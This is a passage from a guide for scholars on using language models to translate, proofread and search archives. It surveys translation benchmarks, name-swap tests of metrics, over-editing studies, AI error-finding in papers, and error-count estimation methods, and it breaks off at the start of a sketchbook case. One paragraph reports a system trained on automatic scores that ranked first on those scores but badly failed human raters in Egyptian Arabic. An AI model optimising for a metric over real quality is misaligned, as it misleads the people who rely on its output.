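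| Marked words | Should be | Type | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | former | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| did not receive | received … only | mistranslation | major | 5 |
| Lacase | Lacaze | name | major | 5 |
| the 3 March | on 3 March | grammar | minor | 1 |
| Total | | | | 16 |

"The former bishop received Mme Lacaze only on 3 March" would have no penalty. In a related scheme, *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), annotators mark errors and their severity, then score the passage from 0 to 100.

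Marking by hand is slow, so researchers also use automatic scores. Many of these compare the output with a *reference translation*, a human translation of the same text. The simplest, such as chrF, count the short runs of letters that the two versions share. XCOMET and MetricX are neural networks trained to predict human marks. Other scores, called *quality estimation*, use only the source and the output. Comparing the output with a reference makes sense only if the reference is good, and recent results have cast doubt on the quality of references.

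### How good the best systems are

Each year WMT collects translations of the same new texts from dozens of systems, and annotators mark these and the human reference in the same way. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, gathered the results of the MQM campaigns from 2022 to 2024, two of which had two references each.

| Year | Languages | Rank of human reference | Reference segments with an error |
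|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1 and 3 of 16 | 30.3% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1 of 16 | 40.5% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1 of 13 | 86.2% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1 of 13 | 58.9% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1 of 13 | 30.2% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12 of 16 | 86.7% |
| 2024 | English to German | 6 and 9 of 19 | 41.9% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8 of 15 | 18.6% |
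| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2 of 15 | 31.8% |

A human reference translation ranked first for five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments, the short passages that annotators mark one at a time, contained at least one error, though many of these errors were minor matters of style. The texts, annotators and guidelines changed from year to year, so the percentages can't show whether human translators got worse. The 86.2% figure for English to Chinese also comes from a campaign with three rounds of annotation, which gave annotators more chances to mark an error.

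By 2024 the test texts had become too easy. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), human annotators nearly always gave the best system for each language between 90 and 100 points out of 100. WMT chose harder texts the next year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs that people evaluated. In ten of those 14, it matched or beat the human translation. The human translation reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs.

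Results varied greatly with the language. From English into Czech, Gemini scored 88.7 and the human reference 84.5. Into Icelandic, the human reference scored 87.5, Gemini 77.6 and every other system less than 70. Into Maasai, an East African language, Gemini came first with 9.8 and the human reference scored 9.6, but Kocmi and colleagues call the translations into Maasai largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead.

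The same campaign gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect. Segments were typically about 100 words or somewhat longer. Across all the translations that people marked, Czech segments averaged 2.2 minor errors and 1.0 major one, and Japanese segments averaged 1.0 minor and 0.2 major. At the average Czech rate, a 300-word letter would contain about three major errors. These averages include weak systems, and the best systems made fewer errors.

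A language model that beats the human reference in a WMT test may still fall far short of a specialist's edition of a medieval charter. Professionals wrote the WMT references, but these don't necessarily get the extra revision that a published or sworn translation would. The texts were modern news, social media posts, speech and stories, which WMT chose so that annotators without specialist knowledge could judge them. Literary texts received the highest marks, perhaps because an annotator who looks for errors can give a high mark to a translation that has lost its author's voice.

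Automatic scores could be badly wrong. They ranked the system Shy-hunyuan-MT first for every language pair but one, and its developers had used such scores as the reward in training. For Egyptian Arabic, human annotators gave this system 3.2 out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human reference translation. Systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a mistake that automatic scores are unlikely to reflect.

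WMT (2026) planned to add instructions about formality, glossaries and document formats to its 2026 campaign, and to have annotators compare several translations of the same text. It told participants that ignoring an instruction now counts as an error. This brings the test closer to the way a scholar would use a model. According to WMT (2026), any reference translations are now machine translations that people have corrected, or that software has selected and reviewed.

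Zouhar and colleagues reproduce an English passage from the 2026 texts, apparently about a racehorse that had been "travelling beautifully". Annotators gave GPT-5.6 Sol's Czech translation a score of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro's and the human translation 90 each, and Google Translate's 70. Google Translate had translated "travelling" with the Czech verb for going on a journey, but an automatic score ranked its version first.

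### Why a wrong name hardly affects the score

Under the example weights, a human annotator would deduct 5 points for "Lacase" in the French letter, but an automatic score might not change at all. Kim and colleagues tested this by scoring a translation against a correct reference, swapping names in the reference, and scoring the same translation again. In one case, "Vicente Siso's painting is exhibited" became "Pablo Picasso's painting is exhibited". If a score is sensitive to names, it should fall after such a swap. They used up to 705 English segments for each of German, Chinese and Korean.

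The score often rose instead. XCOMET scored the translation higher against the wrong names in 27% of segments, and MetricX did so in 23%. In the segments with the fewest swapped names, the figures were 38% and 30%. These segments are the most realistic, since 87% of the real references with a wrong name had exactly one. The study also reports that chrF rose in 98% of segments, often by a lot. This is hard to explain, because chrF counts shared letters and a different name should normally leave fewer of them, so the XCOMET and MetricX results are safer to rely on.

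Replacing one painter's name with another leaves a sentence's grammar, subject and tone unchanged, and these scores mostly respond to such features. Kim and colleagues attribute the fault to how the networks learn rather than to what they can represent. When they gave a translation model the same faulty references to help it, the swapped names hardly changed its output. Comparing XCOMET's ordinary score with a quality estimation score detected swapped names only about as well as guessing.

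The study put the wrong names into the references, not the translations. But a wrong name in a translation produces the same mismatch, so it will probably escape notice just as easily. A high automatic score therefore doesn't guarantee that the names are correct. A simple remedy is to extract all the names, dates and numbers from the source and from the draft, and compare the two lists.

### The Last Translation Benchmark

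When most systems score highly on ordinary texts, their scores no longer show where they fail. The *Last Translation Benchmark*, which Zouhar and colleagues compiled between May and September 2026, collects short texts, averaging 20 words, that leading systems mistranslate. Its 307 contributors, from 207 institutions, supplied 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

A contributor writes a text and a correct translation of it. The platform then shows translations of the same text by up to ten systems. The contributor looks for serious mistakes that the systems share, and writes one or more *verification rules* that a correct translation must follow. A language model checks every translation against every rule. The platform accepts the example only if all but two of the systems break at least one rule and the contributor's own translation breaks none. Another contributor who knows both languages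 then checks that the example is fair and the mistakes are significant. Contributors needed ten attempts on average to find an example that qualified.

One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", is feminine and also means "sister". The men's record shows that these nurses are men, but Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the feminine word. The human translator chose a masculine word for health workers. The rule for this example rejects "sestra" and similar words because they imply that the nurses are women.

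The table shows some of the results for 911 text examples that the team selected partly for their difficulty. The pass rate is the share of examples in which a translation obeys every rule. Six models checked the translations against the rules. The same six also acted as ordinary judges, marking each translation's overall quality without seeing the rules. Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of the six results.

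| Translation by | Pass rate | Mark from model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 90–100% | 62–91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 72–95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28–36% | 76–90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 15–23% | 77–89 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 10–18% | 72–92 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 48–67 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of about 40% on texts chosen for their difficulty. Contributors picked texts because systems had failed on them, and the team then kept the most difficult, so the benchmark does not measure how often errors occur in normal use. It is much more informative about the judges. All six gave Gemini 3.1 Pro's translations a higher average mark than the contributors' correct ones, although more than half of Gemini's broke at least one rule.

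A model that can't work out that the nurses are men is likely to overlook the same mistake when it judges a translation. The rule supplies the missing fact, so the model can check for it. The rules had a similar effect on people. On a sample of 317 examples, 22 annotators fluent in both languages gave the contributors' translations 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. After reading the rules, they gave the contributors' translations 90.8 and Gemini's 68.1, widening the gap from about 4 points to nearly 23. Some annotators may have missed the mistakes at first, and others may have thought the mistakes less important than the contributor did.

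### What changes when a person writes the rules

The team also gave the models the rules before translation. On average, the models passed 7.3% of the examples without rules, 13.0% when they first wrote their own rules, and 89.8% with the contributors' rules.

Some of the rules nearly state the answer. If a rule specifies that "babka" means the pastry, the model no longer has to work out which sense the author intended, which was the difficulty. A rule requiring a creative pun leaves the model much more to do. The rules in the instruction were also used for marking, so a translation could pass by following them even if the rest of it was poor. Some evidence suggests that the translations improved more generally. The average mark from model judges rose from 68.6 to 85.9, and the translations came closer to the contributors' wording. But some rules contain part of that wording, so the second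 improvement is partly automatic.

The result therefore shows that models could usually write an acceptable translation once someone had identified the problem for them. They were much worse at finding the problem themselves, so the result doesn't show that a little guidance lets them solve nine out of ten hard translation problems. To write a rule about the nurses, a model must already have identified them as men, and by then it hardly needs the rule. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the small gain from self-written rules to the extra reasoning involved.

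A list of points that the translation must get right is therefore one of the most useful things a scholar can prepare, provided that someone who knows the source writes it. Asking the model for a list of difficulties is easy but a weak substitute. The contributors could see where up to ten systems had gone wrong before they wrote the rules. Someone starting on a new archive can't do that, but can have the model translate a few pages, check them closely and turn each mistake into a rule for the rest.

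Even with the rule in the instruction, the models failed on about one example in ten, so any point the instruction covers still needs checking. Rules also make checking easier for people with limited knowledge of the language. An editor who couldn't translate the sentence about the nurses can still look up whether a Czech noun is feminine.

### What native speakers found in Indian languages

NVIDIA and the Indian research group AI4Bharat translated English test questions into Indian languages more carefully than most scholars would have the resources to do. In *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026), a model translated each question together with its answer options, so that the options stayed distinct. A model acting as judge then marked the errors and accepted anything that scored at least 98. A model corrected only the marked words in the rest, and the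 judge checked the result again. Nearly 90% of the items passed the first time. Correction reduced the number of items with major or critical errors from 1,721 to 170.

Native speakers then reviewed all the items that still failed and a random fifth of those that had passed. Of the accepted items they reviewed, 26.9% were invalid because the translation had changed the meaning or what the question tested. Of the items the judge had rejected, 54.8% needed changes and the rest were acceptable.

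The results differed widely between languages. Reviewers edited 82.0% of the Punjabi items they saw, but only 35.2% of the Odia items. Nepali had the highest share of valid translations (95.9%), although reviewers edited 60.3% of its items. Tamil (46.6%) and Urdu (49.2%) had the lowest shares of valid translations. The editing rate is a poor measure of how many translations were wrong, because reviewers may also have polished sound ones. Reviewers also saw every item that the judge had rejected, so these figures probably understate the quality of the complete test sets.

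The most common remaining errors were English terms left untranslated or merely respelled, mistranslations, and missing or repeated text. In early trials with a general instruction, models had made subtler errors. They weakened words such as "except", used one everyday word for both "theory" and "hypothesis", and corrected mistakes in the English original. A model might likewise correct a clerk's wrong total in a ledger, so the instruction should tell it to leave such mistakes alone.

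Some translation errors are easy to miss. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) studied test questions that DeepL had translated into European languages. In Danish, a question about a shorter stopping distance became one about a shorter stopping time. In Slovenian, feet became metres, which made the calculation wrong. In French, the answer "Wrong" to a moral question became "Faux", which means factually false. Translation errors were associated with a drop of about 6 to 8 percentage points in models' accuracy. Professional translators marked the errors in 225 items in nine languages. GPT-5.2, the best of five automatic checkers, located 44% of those errors.

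### Latin, classical Telugu and other historical languages

Models usually have less text to learn from in a historical language, and many of its words have changed meaning over time. *Translation & Language Work*, whose worked examples cover Latin, Greek and Hebrew, warns that models smooth over ambiguity and unusual constructions, so scholars should be suspicious of a translation that reads too well. Where a text has gaps, models fill them with plausible words and don't distinguish well-supported restorations from invention. Models similarly made up text for the unreadable region in the Uruguayan archive. The guide recommends treating every completion of a damaged text as a guess, but it gives no error rates.

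A Latin oracle in the Last Translation Benchmark shows how a translation can lose an ambiguity. The words "ibis redibis nunquam in bello morieris" have no punctuation, so "nunquam" ("never") can go with the verb before it, meaning the soldier will never return and will die in war, or with the verb after it, meaning he will return and never die in war. The contributor wanted a German version that kept both meanings, but most models added commas that left only the reading in which the soldier lives. Someone reading that translation alone could not tell that the original was ambiguous. Asking the model to keep such ambiguities, or to describe them in a note, gives readers a chance to see them.

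Another example is a classical Telugu verse about men who face a great bow. All the models garbled it when translating it into modern Telugu, mostly because they misread a sound that is now rare. In the verse, some men are afraid to go near the bow and others try to lift it. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the first group came close and lost, and that the second fought with the bow. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote something unrelated about a forest and mountains. The human translation also had a small error, describing men as crossing the lanes instead of darting into them. These two texts, like the rest of the benchmark, were chosen because they are hard, so they illustrate types of error but not how common those errors are.

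A project most needs to know how many translated passages a specialist would accept, and it can measure this with a trial on its own sources. As with test pages for transcription, the trial should avoid passages with published translations. It should include formulaic, narrative and damaged text in roughly the same proportions as the whole collection. The specialist compares each draft with the source, notes the type of each error, and judges whether the draft is usable as it stands, usable after small changes, or wrong about something that matters.

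The Nepali results suggest that small changes should be counted separately from serious errors. Suppose that of 40 passages from a cathedral archive, 22 are usable as they stand, 12 need small changes and 6 are seriously wrong. The acceptance rate is 55% for someone who wants to quote the drafts directly and 85% for someone who plans to revise them. If five of the six serious errors come from damaged charters, the specialist can translate such charters by hand and use the model for the rest.

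## Proofreading and finding factual errors

A scholar can also give a model a finished text, such as a checked transcription or a draft article, and ask what is wrong with it. The reply may list spelling and grammar mistakes, contradictions within the text, and errors of fact or reasoning together. This invented sentence from a local history contains one of each: "Mrs Hale recieved coal in March 1847, three months before the mine opened in May."

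| Job | What the model might report | What the reviewer must verify |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | "recieved" should be "received" | The word is the author's own and not part of a quotation, and the change leaves the meaning alone |
| Consistency | March to May is two months, not three | Which of the details is wrong, from the source for each |
| Fact or reasoning | The mine opened in 1852 | The date, in a source that the reviewer has opened |

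Correcting "recieved" could introduce an error if the author is quoting a letter, because Mrs Hale may have spelled it that way. The disagreement about the months shows only that something is wrong. The coal may have come in February, or the mine may have opened in June. If a model changes "three" to "two", the sentence becomes consistent but could still be false, because nothing in the text establishes when the mine opened.

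Checking references involves two of these jobs. Matching each citation to a bibliography entry is a consistency check, which needs only the text. Checking whether the cited page supports the claim is a factual check, so someone has to read the page.

### Over-editing

*Over-editing* means changing passages that were already acceptable. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026) measured how much models change when they revise human translations. They used 960 English passages that people had translated into 54 languages and human post-editors had then revised. Six language models received the same first translations and the same task, and rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments, while the human post-editors changed 52%. Across all languages in the complete dataset, the human average was 43%.

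The models were told to improve the translations, which invites changes, so the gap might be smaller if they were told only to correct errors. Some of the rewriting may also have helped. On the automatic score MetricX, where lower is better, revisions by Gemma 4 31B scored 2.8 to 2.9, compared with 3.0 for the human drafts. Revisions by two Olmo models scored 5.1 and 5.7, clearly worse than the drafts. But MetricX can give a better score to a translation with the wrong painter's name, so revisions that score well still need checking. Because the models changed nearly every segment, the reviewer has to compare nearly every segment with the source again.

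The human post-editors were slightly more likely to change word-for-word translations, while the models were slightly more likely to change free ones. The models' tendency is unhelpful in proofreading because a free translation may be the result of careful thought about an idiom.

Over-editing can change what a text says. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to three small commercial models, with instructions ranging from making general revisions to correcting only the grammar.

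One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and changed the reason to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses the comparison. Even when asked for minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed such counts by less than 5%.

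To measure changes in meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each essay into a set of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The models' versions moved further from the first drafts than the students' revisions did, and mostly in the same direction. Style also affects this measure, so it can't show how many essays' arguments changed. The expert's comments may also explain some of the changes, because they dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording. But the models didn't edit more carefully without the comments, and the shift in emotional language grew.

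Telling a model to avoid unnecessary corrections does not reliably prevent them. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) tested an instruction to correct grammar while avoiding both unnecessary and insufficient changes, and overall performance fell. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) had more success with a filter. A model produced several corrected versions of each sentence, and a program kept only the edits that appeared in most of them. This raised a score that weights precision more than recall, and the results depended less on the wording of the instruction. The filter does not fix errors that the model leaves uncorrected.

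### Asking for changes instead of a new text

A scholar can limit over-editing by having the model list its proposed changes instead of rewriting the text. The instruction might read: "List every change you propose. For each one, give the paragraph number, the exact words, the replacement and the reason. Do not return a corrected text." For a grammar check, the instruction can add that style is not a reason to propose a change.

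The reviewer then searches the text for the quoted words. If they don't occur, the model has misquoted the passage and the reviewer drops the proposal. The reason given for each proposal also speeds up the decision. The reviewer can confirm "subject and verb disagree" at a glance, while "improves the flow" is a sign of over-editing. The reviewer makes each accepted change separately, altering only the quoted words.

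At the end, a comparison program, such as the one built into Microsoft Word, lists every difference between the old and new versions. If the model proposed 23 changes and the reviewer accepted 15, the program should find exactly those 15. If it finds a sixteenth, someone has altered the text by accident. The same program also helps when a model has already rewritten a text, because the reviewer can accept or reject each difference it lists.

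Some Wikipedia translators work under a similar rule. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding Hallucinations to Wikipedia Articles*, the group OKA tells them to run an article's opening section through Gemini or ChatGPT. They may use a suggestion only if it improves readability and keeps the meaning, and they must check any change of content first. As the 404 Media title indicates, AI translation still added invented material to Wikipedia, so someone has to enforce a rule like this. Comparing versions by machine makes enforcement much easier.

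### Searching published papers for errors

Finding errors of fact and reasoning is the hardest of the three jobs to test, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real text. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the SPOT benchmark from 83 scientific papers containing 91 errors that the papers' own authors had admitted. Ten models each searched every paper eight times. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors on average, and only 6.1% of its reports matched an admitted error.

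That 6.1% is the share of o3's reports that matched SPOT's list of errors, though it is often read as the share that were true. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that SPOT counts every other report as false, and that at least one of these described a real error. Son and colleagues had considered such cases highly unlikely. Their list has about one error per paper, and later work found several times as many in papers on AI, so more than 6.1% of o3's reports were probably true.

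In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 over 2,500 published AI papers. One model call looked for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 papers.

The researchers examined all 316 mistakes that the checker reported in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. They were judging their own checker, and had picked papers in which it had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so precision on an ordinary paper could differ. Most of the mistakes were minor. In one that they considered serious, a paper said that a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs had 30 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct size in training.

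To measure the checker's catch rate, the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers they had helped to write. The checker found 60%. It did best on mathematics (66.7%) and worst on cross-references (53.8%), although cross-references take no specialist knowledge to check. An ordinary program that lists every table and equation number may check them better.

By 2026 models were catching far more of SPOT's errors, at least in mathematics. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested AI on 29 of SPOT's errors in equations and proofs. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%). Google's tool, which divides a paper into parts, checks the difficult ones at length and merges the reports, found 26 (89.7%). These rates can't be compared directly with the original 21.1%, because the grader was more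 lenient than SPOT's and o3 had also done relatively well on this part of the benchmark.

Running the same model repeatedly also finds more errors, but Jayaram and colleagues explain that it leaves people with many more reports to check. Suppose each run reports ten problems and has a 10% chance of including the one critical error. After ten runs, someone has about 100 reports to read and can expect one of them to be the critical error. Their tool removes duplicates and uses web searches to filter out invented references, but many doubtful reports remain. Authors could try the tool before submitting papers to two computer science conferences. More than 90% of those who answered a survey found the feedback mostly or very helpful, but only 56% at one conference and 65% at the other found it mostly or entirely factual.

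### What models miss

Two studies from November 2026 planted errors to see which kinds AI misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. All the systems combined caught 93, because they missed partly different errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed one paper's statement that it reported all measures and exclusions, and no system pointed out that the researchers might have left some out.

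GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch those 71 errors. Some of the other comments may describe real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check them. Litvak also used a model to identify which comments matched a planted error, and checked only some of the results.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The table shows the percentage of errors caught in the astrophysics preprints. The short instruction was a single sentence asking for a referee's report, and the detailed one was 978 lines long.

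| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short instruction | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed, with tools | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 |
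| GPT-5.5, short | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 |
| Skepthical | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 |

A model can miss many errors it is able to find if the request is vague. Gemini's catch rate tripled when the instructions specified what to check, although GPT-5.5 did almost as well without that detail. Claude caught more wrong numbers when it could write and run small programs to recalculate them.

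Citation errors, such as misquoting a cited result or reversing it, were the hardest to find. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built, retrieves and reads the cited papers, and it caught nearly twice as many of these errors as any other system. It also combines models from three companies, which may account for part of its overall lead. It had no such advantage in machine learning, where three of the other systems caught 58% to 60% of the citation errors, apparently because that literature was already in the models' training data. The contents of a county archive are unlikely to be, so historians should supply the cited pages along with the text they want checked.

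On clean copies of the papers, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%, and mathematics was the main source of false positives. These rates count only clear complaints, not tentative ones. Other models and computer checks classified the complaints as true or false, with very little human review.

Even a correct citation may point to a discredited work. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 studies that journals had retracted or that had other known problems. It judged each one 30 times, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. The model was small and is now old, but a journal can retract an article after any model's training has ended, so the reviewer should look up the status of important references on the journal's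 site or in a database of retractions.

### Wikipedia's featured articles

Encyclopedia articles are closer to most scholars' work than proofs are. For 31 days from 5 October 2025, the Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer gave ChatGPT 5 the day's featured article, one of the 0.1% that have passed the site's strictest review. He told it to "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that the model found a valid error in 28 of the 31 articles. Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors the model alleged, or 68%.

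Several of the errors were inconsistencies. One article gave a New York skyscraper 67 floors in the text and 70 in the summary box, where an apparent vandal had changed the number five years earlier. Another converted 5 miles to 10 kilometres. A subtler error was the claim that a Croatian peninsula had no roads until 1946. The cited source said it had no roads *for vehicular traffic* and mentioned older tracks for pack animals. An editor had dropped the qualification, and readers had to open the source to see exactly what had gone wrong.

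The false alarms were just as specific and plausible. ChatGPT reported that a citation didn't support a game's sales figure, although the cited page mentioned the figure in passing. It measured the distance from an archaeological site to the sea from the wrong point on the coast. It also rejected the official English name of a German decoration. In one case it found a real error but offered a source that didn't support its replacement wording. Bayer sensibly wrote the corrections himself.

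Telling a model to find at least one error may produce false alarms on a page that has none. Bayer was also the only judge, and though he had long experience of Wikipedia, he had no special knowledge of most of the subjects. His test can't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many errors the model missed. A scholar who corrects the errors a model reports in a text also doesn't know how many remain, and needs some way to estimate the number.

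### Estimating what remains with planted errors

One way is to plant errors and see how many the reviewer or model finds. This is called *error seeding*. Suppose a colleague plants 20 errors in a text, and the reviewer finds 16 of them along with 40 real ones. The catch rate on the planted errors is 16/20, or 80%. If it is the same for real errors, then

real errors in the text ≈ 40 / 0.8 = 50

and about 10 remain. The estimate is rough. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could easily lie anywhere between 58% and 92%, which would leave from about 4 to nearly 30 real errors. With 100 planted and 80 found, the range narrows to between about 6 and 16.

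Bianchi and colleagues confirmed 263 mistakes in 60 AI papers, and their checker caught 60% of planted mistakes. The same calculation suggests that the papers contained about 438 mistakes, of which the checker missed about 175, or about three per paper.

Planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the catch rate will be too high and the estimate of remaining errors too low. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models caught nearly all of them, and the experiment became informative only once the set included deletions. In a transcription, "Hall" for "Hale" or a missing line is a better test than a nonsense word like "tonmunti".

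Planted errors can also be too minor to be worth reporting. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a model planted errors in conference papers, and two people inspected 35 of these errors. Both accepted 22 as errors that a review should catch, and both dismissed 9 as too minor to mention. If a reviewer rightly ignores such minor errors, the catch rate looks too low and the text seems worse than it is. The person who plants the errors should therefore check each one, keep a list, and later use the comparison program to confirm that all of them have been removed.

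### Estimating what remains with two proofreaders

Another method needs no planted errors. In "Probabilities in Proofreading" (1976), the mathematician George Pólya supposed that two people proofread the same text independently. Let M be the unknown number of errors, and let the two people find shares p and q of them. The first finds A errors, the second finds B, and C errors are on both lists. Then

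A ≈ pM, B ≈ qM, C ≈ pqM

and multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives

M ≈ AB / C

Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* estimates the number of errors that two proofreaders have both missed as (A − C)(B − C) / C, where A and B are the numbers each found and C is the number both found. If one proofreader finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 are the same, the total is about 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they have found 36, so about 4 remain. The example also notes that demographers use the same method to estimate births and deaths missing from records.

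This estimate is unreliable when the counts are small. With an overlap of 16 instead of 18, the estimate of remaining errors would rise from 4 to 7, and with no overlap at all the formula divides by zero. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) proves that the estimate is nearly always close when the text has enough errors. But if each proofreader catches 70% of them, the theorem gives no assurance of coming within 20% of the true total until there are more than about 4,300 errors. In practice the formula does better than this guarantee, but an estimate from a few dozen errors is only a rough guide.

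A more serious problem is that some errors are easier to find than others. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* contrasts typos such as "adn" and "hte", which most readers notice at once, with a wrong cross-reference to an equation, which is harder to spot. Suppose a text has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and each proofreader finds 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | All |
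|---|---|---|---|
| Actually in the text | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by each proofreader | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Found by both | 40.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Actually remaining | 0.5 | 24.5 | 25 |

Applied to the whole text, the formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 errors. The two proofreaders have found 75, so the formula implies that 5 remain, but the true number is 25. The easy errors fill both lists and make the overlap large, which makes the proofreaders look more thorough than they are. Errors that are hard for both mostly appear on neither list, so they barely affect the estimate. Distributed Proofreaders is a volunteer project that corrects scanned books for free publication online. Its *Confidence in Page Algorithm* reports strong evidence from the project's own pages that some errors are harder to find than others, and warns that Pólya's formula then underestimates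 how many remain.

Calculating the total separately for each type of error removes the bias in this example, as the columns for easy and hard errors show. In a real text the types are less clear-cut, so some bias will remain. The estimate also leaves out any error that neither proofreader could find, such as a line missing from a transcription that both read without the image. If the proofreaders are two runs of the same model, or two models that tend to make the same mistakes, they will find too many of the same errors and the estimated total will be too low.

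Other faults push the estimate up. If one proofreader is good at names and the other at sums, their lists will overlap very little, and the formula will give far more errors than there are. False alarms also raise the estimate, because they usually lengthen one list without adding to the overlap. If 5 of the first proofreader's 30 findings were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimated total from 40 to about 33 (25 × 24 / 18). Both lists therefore need checking before anyone calculates the estimate, especially when a model wrote one of them.

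## Searching archives and answering historical questions

Unlike a proofreader, who already has the text, a historian with a question must first find the evidence, which may be in a footnote, a catalogue or a box that nobody has photographed. Models can now do much of this searching as *agents*, which run a search, read what they find, choose what to look for next and repeat until they have an answer or stop without one. An agent may open hundreds of pages, but the historian sees only the final report unless the program keeps a log.

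### Setting up a search

Researchers should ask questions that evidence could settle. "Who made these drawings?" has one answer, and a single letter might prove it. *Lighthouse* (Aydin, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for civil rights archives in South Carolina and gives a broader example: "How did people in South Carolina fight for voting rights?" That question has many acceptable answers, and an agent's answer depends on which documents it retrieves. The traditional account of the civil rights movement runs from a Supreme Court ruling on schools in 1954 to the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Many of South Carolina's most important court cases date from the late 1940s, so an agent that kept to the traditional dates would omit them without writing anything false. Asking for the documents is safer, as is asking a narrower question, such as which cases between 1944 and 1950 concerned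 Black voters' right to take part in the Democratic primary.

The instruction should make the answer easy to check. It might read: "For every claim, give the source, the page and the exact words. Separate what you have read yourself from what another author reports. List the sources you could not open. Say what evidence would prove your answer wrong."

Someone then has to check that every source the agent cites exists, matches its description and contains the quoted words, and that those words support the claim. Aydin and colleagues cite earlier research in which even random citations raised people's trust in an answer. Readers may therefore be less careful with an answer that has many citations, even though it gives them more to check.

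The next step is to test the answer against evidence the agent has not seen. An agent finds a candidate by looking for someone who fits the clues, so the fit proves little by itself. If there are 500 wrong candidates and each has a 1% chance of fitting the clues by accident, about five will fit as well as the right person does. A new document can help rule those five out.

Last, the historian looks for what the agent missed. One way is to list ten relevant documents in advance, leave them out of the instruction and count how many the agent finds. If it finds seven, its catch rate on known documents is 70%. The documents a historian already knows are probably easier to find, so the catch rate for all relevant documents is likely to be lower.

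### The anonymous sketchbook at Yale

In 2020 Yale University's Beinecke Library bought an anonymous sketchbook of an 1808 journey from Montreal to Fort William, on Lake Superior, and back. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings or watercolours, and only three of those are dated. The first shows the coast of Newfoundland from a passing ship, so the artist had probably just crossed the Atlantic. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist. In autumn 2026, while testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, he gave it the same task, which he expected to be impossible.

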